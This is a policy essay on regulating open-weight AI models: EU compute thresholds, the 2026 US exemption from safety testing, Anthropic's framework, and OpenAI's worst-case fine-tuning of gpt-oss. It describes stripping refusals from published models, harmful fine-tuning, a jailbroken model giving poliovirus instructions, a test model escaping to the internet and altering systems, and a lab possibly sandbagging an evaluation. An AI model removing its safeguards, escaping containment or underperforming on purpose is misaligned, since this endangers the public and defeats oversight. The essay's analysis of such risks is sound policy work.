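Take an open-weight model with 400 billion weights, whose developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. The training took about

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations,

so the Act presumes that the model has systemic risk. A modifier becomes a provider above a third of that figure, or 1.2 × 10^25 operations. The table applies the same formula to three invented modifications.

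| Modification | Tokens | Operations | Share of the threshold | New provider? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A stranger removes the model's refusals | 1 million | 2.4 × 10^18 | One five-millionth | No |
| A hospital group adapts the model to its records | 500 million | 1.2 × 10^21 | One ten-thousandth | No |
| A company trains the model much further | 6 trillion | 1.44 × 10^25 | 120% | Yes |

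The company in the last row must notify the Commission and take on all the systemic-risk duties for its version. Its documentation only has to cover its changes. The hospital group has no duties as a model provider, although it may have others under the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI.

If the company neither knew nor could estimate how much computing power was used to train the original model, a lower threshold would apply. For a model with systemic risk, this is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The company would then become a provider after training on roughly 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 5 trillion. A developer that discloses nothing about its training run can make the rule stricter for people who build on its model.

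The table also shows that the one-third rule does not identify the most worrying alterations. Removing a model's refusals takes almost no computing power, as the Californian legislature's analysts pointed out about SB 1047. The Commission's underlying test is whether an alteration significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and one could argue that removing refusals changes the risk a great deal. The one-third rule is only indicative, so the Commission might accept that argument in an extreme case. The Commission's guidelines also do not bind the courts.

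Making a stranger who modifies the model a provider would achieve little, because he is unlikely to file a risk assessment. The guidelines justify the threshold for becoming a provider partly by saying that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change the systemic risk. This implies that it should foresee the effects of small ones, and the Code's requirement to withstand fine-tuning attacks supports this reading. The original developer therefore has to consider what strangers might do with the model before publishing it, as it would have under SB 1047. The EU threshold grows with the size of the model, whereas SB 1047 used a fixed figure of 3 × 10^25 operations.

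### Open-source stewards under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, which sets security rules for software and connected devices, is more lenient towards open-source organisations than the AI Act is. Its main duties are due to apply from 11 December 2027. A manufacturer must assess its product's security, fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period that usually lasts at least five years, and correct, withdraw or recall a product that breaks the rules.

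The Cyber Resilience Act has a category for the "open-source software steward", an organisation such as a foundation that gives sustained support to open-source software meant for commercial use without being its manufacturer. A steward must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities and report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, so far as it is involved in developing the software. It has no duty to recall the software. The authorities can require it to correct failures to meet its own duties, but they cannot fine it. Companies that build the software into commercial products have the manufacturer's duties for those products.

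This division matches duties to knowledge and control more closely than the AI Act's rules for powerful open models do. A non-profit that published a model trained with more than 10^25 operations in the course of a commercial activity would have the same systemic-risk duties as Google, and could face the same kinds of fine. Under a steward category for AI, a foundation could keep a security policy and pass on reports, while the companies that sold products built on the model did the monitoring.

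The steward regime would suit accidental faults better than deliberate misuse. When a steward announces a flaw in a widely used program, most users want the repaired version because the flaw exposes them to attack. Somebody who uses a model to attack others has no reason to install a safer version. Because the regime relies on cooperation between people who mostly want the same thing, it would work reasonably well for ordinary open models but poorly for a model that could help cause a catastrophe.

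### Too strict or too weak?

Developers that publish open weights have disagreed about the Code. Meta, then the best-known American publisher of open weights, refused to sign it, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports. Joel Kaplan, its global affairs chief, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Özcan and colleagues write that the French developer Mistral, which also publishes open weights, reportedly committed to it. The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, also included Google, IBM and OpenAI, which all publish some open weights, but none of the large Chinese developers.

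Meta's refusal to sign the code is weak evidence that open-weight developers cannot comply, because Kaplan's complaint applied equally to hosted models and Meta remained subject to the Act itself. Mistral's commitment suggests that at least one open-weight developer expected to be able to comply, though signing the code is easier than following it. During the drafting, industry representatives also objected to the access, engineering help and computing power that outside evaluators might request, and asked the Commission to recognise bug bounties and responsible disclosure as alternatives. Developers who publish their weights can provide access more easily than engineering help or computing power.

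A more specific worry for open-weight developers is how long the duties last. The guidelines count a model's use as part of its life, and people can use published weights indefinitely. The Code reduces the burden by requiring signatories to update their reports every six months only for their most capable models, and by letting them skip an update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and available tools have not changed. Even so, a small company that published one large model and then moved on might have to keep checking for incidents for years.

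Özcan and colleagues, by contrast, worry that powerful open models will escape scrutiny. They compare Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which the company flagged as a possible chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risk, with DeepSeek's open-weight R1. The May 2025 version of R1 scored higher on general benchmarks, yet DeepSeek released it with minimal constraints. The companies applied very different standards, but the comparison does not show that R1 was more dangerous because, as Özcan and colleagues acknowledge, general benchmarks differ from Anthropic's undisclosed tests for dangerous knowledge.

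They propose a tiered system, first published in July 2025 and reissued in February 2026, in which developers earn greater openness by demonstrating safety. A developer might have to make a "safety case", a structured argument with precise claims about a model's safety and the evidence for each. Government AI safety institutes would develop the risk thresholds and test methods. Models that passed could be openly released, and those that posed a credible threat would stay under restricted access. Özcan and colleagues want to judge advanced models separately from the rest, since some of the ten most downloaded open-weight text generators were about 400 times larger than others.

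The proposal is technically feasible because the decision comes before publication, when the developer can still withhold the weights. Its main difficulty is that tests can show that a model is dangerous more easily than they can show that nobody will ever make it dangerous. A regulator that demanded near certainty would raise the same problem that open-source groups had with "reasonable assurance" in SB 1047. A workable threshold would have to specify which attacks the developer must test against, how much money and skill to assume the attacker has, and how much help the model may give beyond what existing tools provide.

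The Centre for Future Generations, the think tank that published the report, also warns against a two-tier system in which closed models face rigorous checks and similar open ones get minimal oversight. The Act gives both kinds of model the same duties above the threshold, but a two-tier system could still arise in practice. The AI Office can ask a hosting company for its usage records and, if they reveal serious problems, for the model's withdrawal. An open-weight model will have few usage records to examine, and withdrawing it will leave millions of copies in use. To give the public similar protection, the AI Office would have to examine an open model more closely before release. But the Code lets providers submit their safety report as late as the day a model goes on the market, and a provider acting in good faith can submit an interim report then and the full one up to 15 business days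 later. This delay does little harm if the model is hosted, because the provider can still switch it off. But thousands of people might download an open model's weights before the AI Office reads the full report.

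## The 2026 dispute over safety testing for open-weight models in the United States

In August 2026 the Trump administration asked American developers to submit their most capable hosted models for government testing before release, but it exempted open-weight models. The exemption is odd, because developers can test a model before publishing its weights just as they can before hosting it. They cannot monitor or recall other people's copies afterwards, but the programme apparently requires neither.

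The exemption followed several weeks of public argument about open weights. The two sides often argued about different policies, since one mostly criticized a ban while the other mostly defended a safety test.

### From Kimi K3 to the exemption

In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that approached the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. The Manhattan Institute reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model, which means training K3 on Fable's outputs. Moonshot denied that its gains came from distillation and credited changes to the model's architecture, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

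PPC Land summarises an Axios report of 20 July on repeated attempts within the administration to restrict Chinese open models. The Commerce Department had considered putting Chinese developers on its Entity List, which would have cut off American access to them without a licence. The White House had considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared stifling innovation blocked these plans, but opinion within the administration had since shifted towards restrictions, partly because some of those officials had left. All the plans would have restricted models because of their origin, regardless of their capabilities.

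On 24 July a coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft responded with an open letter. The original version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has 25 signatories, including Meta, IBM and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend. PPC Land counted 77 signatories in its article on Anthropic's reply of 27 July. It dates that count to 24 July, but the count must be slightly later because it includes Google and OpenAI. Willison counted 235 on 2 August. The version on Microsoft's website, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 270 as of 3 August, and Anthropic is not among them.

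In his reply of 27 July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that mandatory testing of capable models was close to a consensus and that the administration had recently moved towards it. Eight days later, officials described their testing framework to the leading AI companies. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported for the Wall Street Journal that the framework covered only closed American models with state-of-the-art abilities in cybersecurity and hacking. It exempted American companies' open-weight models and did not cover Chinese open models.

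The framework carries out an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), the order allows the government to get access to certain models in the 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, although Ramkumar reports that industry executives thought it risky to skip the review. Xinhua adds that the White House did not intend to publish the framework, and that an exempt open model might face review later if its abilities improved sharply. The public therefore knows about the exemption only through anonymous sources, including three people cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026).

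### Where Amodei and the signatories disagree

The signatories argue that open weights let organisations build on advanced models without training their own, and use small, cheap models for jobs that don't need a large one. They also argue that open weights increase competition and keep customers from depending on one provider. They want the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas".

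The signatories concede that developers lose control of published weights and that people can make altered versions that are hard to trace. They respond that defenders need models as good as those attackers use, and that many outside researchers can find and fix faults in an open model. They add that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

In a statement published by Anthropic, Amodei agrees about access, customer control and, in at least some uses, competition. He also agrees that targeted legal and commercial rules should deal with illicit distillation. He opposes a ban on American businesses using Chinese open models, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". Besides testing, he wants tighter controls on chip sales to China and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation.

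He rejects the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He gives the example of biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence takes years even in the best case.

Amodei slightly overstates the signatories' position, since they wrote that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety. They also had a different danger in mind, as their example is a cyberattack, where a defender can sometimes repair a flaw within days. Publishing a model could help defenders against hackers and also help somebody make a biological virus.

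The evidence from cybersecurity is mixed. According to the Manhattan Institute, safeguards on leading hosted models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help when it investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents in July. Hugging Face finished the investigation on its own servers with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. But in October, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. These examples show that both attackers and defenders use open models, but not which side gains more.

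A test could measure cyber and biological abilities separately, but a developer publishes one set of weights containing both. The developer would have to remove the biological knowledge to publish only the useful part. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training models in modules, which he thinks may be a promising way to make open models safer.

The letter's signatories also want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", a phrase that is harder to reconcile with testing. Amodei could agree if a test result counts as demonstrating a harm. But if somebody must already have suffered the harm, the protection would come too late for an open-weight model.

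### The accusation of a ban

David Sacks, an outside White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". PPC Land treats Amodei's statement as in effect a reply to Sacks. Masnick charges in his headline that Anthropic wants to ban whatever makes open models good. This is a subtler charge than Sacks's, because a rule could make open models useless while leaving them legal.

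There were some grounds for suspicion. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the three biggest names missing from the first version of the letter, had the most to gain from a crackdown. According to Lichtenberg (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had warned Washington about strong Chinese open models. An anonymous source told Axios that leading AI laboratories or their allies proposed a ban on open-source models to the administration every three to five months. PPC Land's account of this claim does not name the laboratories, and Amodei says Anthropic has never advocated a ban.

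The letter's supporters had commercial interests too. Shepard (2026) notes that wider use of open models could increase sales of Nvidia's chips. Because a company can propose a good rule for selfish reasons, or accidentally exclude its competitors with a well-meant one, Anthropic's detailed proposals are better evidence of what its rules would do than its motives are.

### Anthropic's framework, provision by provision

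In June, before the argument over Kimi K3, Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, a set of proposals mainly for the US federal government. The part on developers' duties does not mention open weights, so its effect on open-weight models depends on the provision.

| Provision | What it would require | Could a publisher of open weights comply? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size thresholds | Duties only for developers that train models with over 10^25 operations, and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development | Most would have no duties |
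| Testing and disclosure | Tests for four kinds of catastrophic risk, and published results | Yes |
| Outside evaluation | Access to models and unredacted reports for an independent evaluator | Yes |
| Incident reports | A report within 15 days of discovering a serious incident | Yes, for incidents it learns about |
| Security | Protection of weights and training systems from theft | Yes, until it publishes the weights |
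| Assessment "as deployed" | No significant risk of catastrophe once safeguards are taken into account | Only if the model is safe enough without safeguards that users can remove |
| Limits on released models | In extreme cases, restrictions on use and access | Only for copies it controls |

The thresholds would exempt volunteers, universities and most start-ups. For example, a start-up that trained an open model with 3 × 10^25 operations would exceed the computing threshold, but it would have no duties if it earned $60 million a year and spent $400 million on research and development, because both figures are below the financial thresholds. Google and Meta would have duties whether or not they published weights. PPC Land reports that in July 2025 Anthropic proposed a revenue threshold of only $100 million, so the company's later proposal would affect fewer of its smaller competitors.

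However, Amodei's July statement goes further than the framework. He called for tests of "all sufficiently capable models" and supported exempting less capable ones, including those from start-ups and universities. If the start-up's model matched the leading models, it would presumably need a test under his statement but not under the framework. *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, considers a capability threshold with an exemption for smaller developers the right structure, but warns that AI companies should not set the thresholds alone.

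The testing duty covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could worsen those dangers. A developer would publish a "system card" describing the tests and their results when it released a significantly more capable model or weakened its safeguards. It would also publish an overall risk report at least every six months, and neither the testing nor the reporting would require access to users' machines.

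Outside evaluation is as possible for open models as for closed ones. The evaluator must see the developer's most capable models, which may include unpublished ones, and may publish its disagreements with the developer. A company above the thresholds can probably afford this. A stricter discussion draft in Congress would require large developers to hire licensed auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Developers would still have to pay for the audits, but they would not need to control copies of their models.

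The incident rule could, oddly, require more reports from open-weight developers with restrictive licences than from those with permissive ones. Reportable incidents include "unauthorized, deliberate, malicious modification" of a model's weights. A developer whose licence forbids removing the model's refusals might have to report every altered version it finds on Hugging Face. Under Apache 2.0, which allows modification, the same change is arguably authorised and needs no report. Legislators could fix this by limiting the rule to weights that the developer has not published.

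The security section raises a similar problem because Anthropic wants developers to watch for unauthorised distillation of their models, which the publisher of an open-weight model cannot detect on other people's machines. The model's licence may permit distillation anyway. The specific recommendation is easier to meet because it only sets up channels for reporting attacks that developers know about. Security measures should also match the consequences of theft, and theft has no consequences if anyone can already download the weights.

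### Assessment "as deployed"

The framework imposes stricter requirements when an assessment finds that a model, "as deployed", poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with its safeguards. For a hosted model, the deployed version includes the provider's classifiers and account bans. For an open-weight model, the phrase could mean the model as the developer published it, with its refusals intact, or the model as people will foreseeably use it, with the refusals removed. The second reading makes more sense if the aim is to prevent catastrophes.

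Suppose a thousand people a year ask a model to help them make a biological weapon, and without safeguards it could help them all. If the developer hosts the model behind classifiers that stop 99% of them, 10 get help. If the developer publishes the weights and 400 of the thousand find a copy without refusals, at least 400 get help. An evaluator could reasonably pass the hosted version and fail the open one, although the model is the same. If the developer had filtered the training data so well that the model could help only five of the thousand, the open version would help fewer people than the original model behind classifiers.

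This part of the framework would therefore rule out some open releases because they are dangerous, not because the developer lacks usage logs. Anthropic also suggests that regulators hold models of equivalent capability to the same standard. An open-weight developer might argue that its model should get the same result as an equally capable hosted one, but a regulator could answer that the same standard applies to both and only the hosted model meets it.

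### Remedies after release

Anthropic lists three possible remedies for violations. A regulator could fine the developer, stop it from deploying further covered models until it corrected the violation, or, in extreme cases, restrict use of a model already released.

The middle remedy could be worse for open-weight developers than it looks. Suppose a company publishes a model's weights and an evaluator then finds that the model could help cause a catastrophe. A company that hosts its model could correct the violation by patching or withdrawing the model, but the publisher could not remove the danger from copies already downloaded. Under a strict reading, the rule might bar the publisher from ever deploying another covered model. A sensible law would treat the violation as corrected once the developer has done everything in its power.

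Restrictions on models already released raise the same problem as a recall under the EU AI Act. A developer that expected an order to stop everyone else from using its model would be unwise to release it.

Anthropic presents these remedies as options, not firm recommendations, and suggests that legislators could start with something lighter. It also proposes checks on the regulator, such as requiring it to go to court or limiting it to listed violations. On this evidence, the accusation of a ban is wrong about the testing proposals but partly right about the remedies. The strictest versions could deter large developers from publishing weights, even for models that passed their tests, because a later finding might leave them with a violation they could not correct.

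### MacCarthy's case against the exemption

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, criticized the federal exemption on 13 August in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy 2026). He agrees with the industry letter that banning open models as a category would be a terrible idea, but argues that the government's reasons for supervising the safety of closed models also apply to open ones.

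MacCarthy's best example is Meta. During a cybersecurity test, its hosted model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a testing company's mistake and altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of a newer version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no sense in excusing it from the same rigorous testing merely because Meta will give it away. The principle holds even though the example fits the federal programme imperfectly. Ramkumar reports that Meta might not have had to submit its closed models either.

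MacCarthy could also have made an argument from the programme's design. The tests apply only to models with state-of-the-art abilities, and open models generally trail the leading closed ones by some months, so most of them would not have been tested even without an exemption. The exemption therefore matters only for open models capable enough to require testing.

Defenders of the exemption can reply that testing an open model is pointless, because anyone can remove its safeguards after it passes. MacCarthy answers that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning them or distilling their abilities into another model. This is true but not very persuasive, because a company hosting a closed model can notice and stop such attempts.

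It would be better for the tests to include a version of the model without safeguards. MacCarthy mentions an experiment by Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI, who asked such a version of a Chinese open model how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and it gave him instructions. MacCarthy does not say whether the instructions would have worked, but a government laboratory could find that out before a developer published the weights.

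MacCarthy thinks that reviews must come with a ban on models that fail them. He quotes the AI writer Tony Peng making the usual objection, that people share published weights around the world within minutes, so an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. MacCarthy replies that governments ban guns and child pornography although some criminals still get them. He argues that people would have to download a banned model from a platform such as Hugging Face or run it on servers from companies such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. American law can reach all of these companies, and a ban would make the model unattractive to ordinary users.

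This does not account for people privately passing weights to each other. Copyright infringement, another of MacCarthy's comparisons, is a closer comparison than guns because files, like weights, can be copied for free. Copyright law has reduced piracy but has not come close to ending it.

A ban might still be worthwhile if it stopped the attackers of most concern. Mishcon de Reya's analysis suggests that restricting weights hinders less capable attackers but does little against anyone able to train or steal a model. A novice who needs an AI model to explain basic virology may also struggle to find banned weights and run them on private hardware, but a foreign intelligence service would not. MacCarthy's ban is therefore easier to justify where the main fear is amateurs, and for large models that need expensive servers.

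A ban is also much easier to enforce against an American developer before it publishes anything. MacCarthy recognises that developers and servers abroad are the real difficulty. He proposes cooperating with China and requiring any model sold in the United States to comply with American safety rules. Amodei likewise writes that testing must be global to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest.

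### Testing before release and control afterwards

Several participants blurred the difference between a duty to test a model before release and a duty to monitor or revoke it afterwards.

The industry letter described how developers lose control of models after release, then argued against prohibition. It did not say whether the "premature restrictions" it opposed included mandatory tests. TechRadar called the letter vague enough to read in many ways, which may have helped it attract so many signatures, since companies could sign it whether they supported or opposed such tests.

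Sacks wrote of eliminating competitors, although Amodei's proposed test would eliminate only models that failed it. Amodei also made his own position look simpler than it was. In his statement, he called for tests but did not mention restricting models already released, an option in his company's framework. He was consistent in citing the difficulty of monitoring and withdrawing models as a reason to test them, since a developer that cannot correct a mistake after release has more reason to look for it beforehand.

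MacCarthy asks Congress for "pre-deployment and ongoing AI risk assessment and mitigation" for both open and closed models. A publisher can keep assessing its model by retesting it when researchers discover new attacks, but it can mitigate new risks only in copies whose holders accept an update.

Some members of the House of Representatives wanted the government to have the power to act after a model's release. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports on a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. The bill was published the day before the industry letter. OpenAI's hosted models had prompted the bill, and a shutdown order would work best on hosted models. As with SB 1047, the effect on open-weight models would depend on whose copies developers had to shut down.

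The White House made the opposite mistake in August. It exempted open-weight developers from a safety test they could have taken, when it should have exempted them from having to control other people's copies of their models.

### Developments since October

The administration has kept to voluntary measures. On 29 September six technology companies, including Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on AI safety. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes commitments to outside audits and to internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment. Several signatories publish open weights and cannot monitor those models on other people's machines. This causes no legal problem under a voluntary accord, but it might if a statute copied the accord's wording.

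On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. At a White House meeting on 12 November, members discussed testing models before release, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying a Bloomberg report. Testing remained voluntary. Officials also recommended limiting companies' liability for cyber incidents for 12 months to encourage more reporting. As of early December, no public sign appears to exist that the exemption for open models has ended.

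Congress has been more interested in promoting American open models. On 1 September, it advanced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act. According to *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, a hostile commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, the bill would encourage the use of qualifying American open models and require regular public announcements about the risks of models from foreign adversaries. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) argues that the United States should make safer open models a national priority because it would otherwise leave the field to China.

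In October the Manhattan Institute proposed a way to produce such models. The leading laboratories want an antitrust safe harbour, which would let them cooperate against security threats and distillation without facing competition lawsuits. Under the proposal, a laboratory that used the safe harbour would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, provided each model first passed an independent risk evaluation.

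The proposal separates testing from later control, since the laboratory would not need to monitor or recall models it had published. It also gives laboratories a reason to publish weights, which most regulation discourages. The Manhattan Institute admits that only a narrow range of models would be strong enough to compete with Chinese models, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the laboratories' intellectual property.

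A laboratory that wanted the legal protection but not the competition might also have an incentive to let its model fail the evaluation. It could leave in a dangerous ability that it could have filtered out, then say that publishing the model would be irresponsible. The evaluator would need to check whether the laboratory had made a reasonable effort to produce a publishable version, and the government would need to withdraw the protection if it had not.

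Chinese developers have meanwhile become more cautious. In August, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argued that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness against control. In October, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed an export ban on AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Ding and Anderson report that "world-leading" language models could also face limits on deployment abroad. Tencent and Moonshot have since reduced the offensive cyber abilities of new models, and Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. American controls on overseas computing power may also delay the next Chinese models.

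These changes make the international cooperation that Amodei and MacCarthy want somewhat more plausible, because Beijing now has its own reasons to keep some models from spreading. But an analyst quoted by Ding and Anderson thinks Beijing increasingly sees cyber abilities as strategic assets. A government that sees them this way might stop companies from publishing a powerful hacking model but keep the model for its own use, which an agreement to test models before publication would not prevent.

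## OpenAI's gpt-oss and testing before release

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers trained private copies to be as dangerous as they could make them, to learn what an attacker might do with the model after its release. The White House later excused open-weight developers from government testing, but OpenAI had already shown that a developer can run a demanding test before publishing. Such a test can replace monitoring and revocation only if it finds the serious dangers and its result stays valid for as long as people use the model.

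### The worst-case study

Developers of open models usually test how often the published version refuses harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) point out that an attacker can alter that version, so they simulated two kinds of harmful fine-tuning. One rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to 0% without lowering its general abilities. The other also trained it to do better at biology or hacking, using tools such as a web browser. They assumed an attacker with considerable expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

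They compared the results with those of three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and o3, a hosted OpenAI model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous abilities. In biology, a model reaches High if it makes novices meaningfully more able to create a known biological threat than they would be without it.

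| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against human experts | Against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long written answers about creating biological threats | Above the experts' rough score of 20% | Lower | About the same |
| Multiple-choice questions on obscure laboratory know-how | Above most individual experts, below their consensus | One point higher | About the same as Kimi K2 |
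| Correcting errors in published laboratory procedures | Lower | Lower | Slightly higher than DeepSeek R1 |
| Correcting errors in unpublished procedures | Lower | Lower | Clearly higher |

The fine-tuned model was good at answering questions about biology but worse at working out why an experiment had failed, a skill a novice in a laboratory would badly need. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran further tests with OpenAI. On average, the model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

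The hacking results were less alarming. The team trained the model on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, but its score on professional-level puzzles barely changed and stayed below o3's. In five simulated computer networks, no model completed an attack without hints. Most failures had little to do with hacking skill. The model managed its time badly, misused its tools or abandoned promising approaches, so more hacking practice did not help much.

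OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field even after this training. As a further reason to consider the release acceptable, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that one or more existing open models nearly matched the fine-tuned version on most of the biology tests.

Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with those and overstated what gpt-oss added. But they used small training sets and fairly simple tools, and they did not try putting back the biological documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, so a real attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss than they did.

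### A pass mark that outsiders could not see

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to criticise its method: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. By OpenAI's count, they made 22 recommendations, and it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as most urgent. For instance, it added training data on laboratory procedures and built the test on unpublished procedures so that the model could not have seen the answers online.

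METR (2025) made 17 of those recommendations and considers five of its six urgent ones implemented. In the sixth, METR asked what score would have counted as High. This mattered because o3, the model OpenAI used as a marker, had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, and the fourth, on published laboratory procedures, seemed to keep it below the High threshold. OpenAI replied that it decided such questions through a "holistic process". When METR asked again, the company said it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not disclose them.

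Because OpenAI's pass mark is secret, nobody outside the company can check whether gpt-oss passed comfortably or narrowly. That is tolerable in a voluntary test, and OpenAI did more than it had to. It would be a serious defect in a legal test, since a developer that sets a secret pass mark can also change it. The regulator, at least, would have to know the pass mark before seeing the results.

In METR's review, OpenAI accepted only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain, and it did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR removed a reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request, though it says its conclusions did not change.

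### Tests of newer models

Few developers seem to have followed OpenAI's example quickly. None of the other 2025 model families in Casper and colleagues' review came with a test like OpenAI's. Google told the Financial Times in May 2026 that its open models go through rigorous internal safety evaluations before launch. A person close to Meta told the newspaper that the company assesses its open models' capabilities before release and withholds any version that poses a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations. Neither source mentioned deliberately training a model to do harm. Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 included an outside check, but it is unclear how many developers of 2026 models have tried to find the worst case as OpenAI did.

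Government institutes have tested some of these models themselves. The Decoder reports that the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K3. They found it better at offensive cyber tasks than any other open-weight model they had seen, though far behind the leading American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. The British institute had planned to start testing once the weights were public. Results from that stage can be used to warn defenders, but they come too late to inform the decision to publish.

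OpenAI's August 2025 conclusion may also be out of date for the field as a whole. A month earlier, OpenAI had begun treating its hosted ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. If open models trailed hosted ones by six to twelve months in biology, as Casper and colleagues estimate for capabilities in general, some would have matched ChatGPT Agent between January and July 2026. This is only an extrapolation, and no published test appears to confirm it. But Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach High, and that developers would then need new methods to keep releasing models safely.

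### Safeguards that come off in minutes

A regulator would learn very little from testing the published version of an open-weight model, because its refusals can be removed after release. The Financial Times showed this in May 2026 with the safety company Alice, using a freely available tool to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware, according to the report carried by The Irish Times, *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about spreading a toxic gas indoors and wrote code for stealing credit card details.

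The tool's creator said people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which others had downloaded 13 million times. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's newer Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. These are his own figures, and one user may account for many downloads, but the practice is clearly common. Researchers at Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI later tested 21 popular open-weight models and could defeat the built-in safeguards of all of them, according to the University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026).

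The newspaper's test shows that the models will answer, but not that the answers would help anyone commit a crime they could not have committed before. One question asked for the lethal dose of a well-known poison, a figure also found in reference books. To judge the danger, one has to know whether the model has dangerous knowledge that it normally refuses to share, and whether a developer can leave that knowledge out.

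### Knowledge the model never had

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that leaving dangerous material out of the training data can work. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens of text. They trained some on the full dataset and others on versions from which they had removed documents that seemed to concern biological threats. A keyword search that needed little compute flagged suspicious documents, and in one version a small classifier then restored some of the harmless ones. The strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of documents.

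The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered model on questions related to biological weapons, and about as well on unrelated subjects. The researchers then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on the missing material for 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens. The filtered models still did much worse on the weapons questions than the unfiltered model, whereas a few hundred steps are enough to defeat earlier defences.

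That is a large improvement on a low base. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors. At an assumed $3 per processor-hour, it would have cost about $100, whereas OpenAI imagined an attacker who could spend $1 million. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run many more. They think good training material is harder to get, since the documents and questions they used cost more than $200,000 to make. However, a state laboratory would already have better material.

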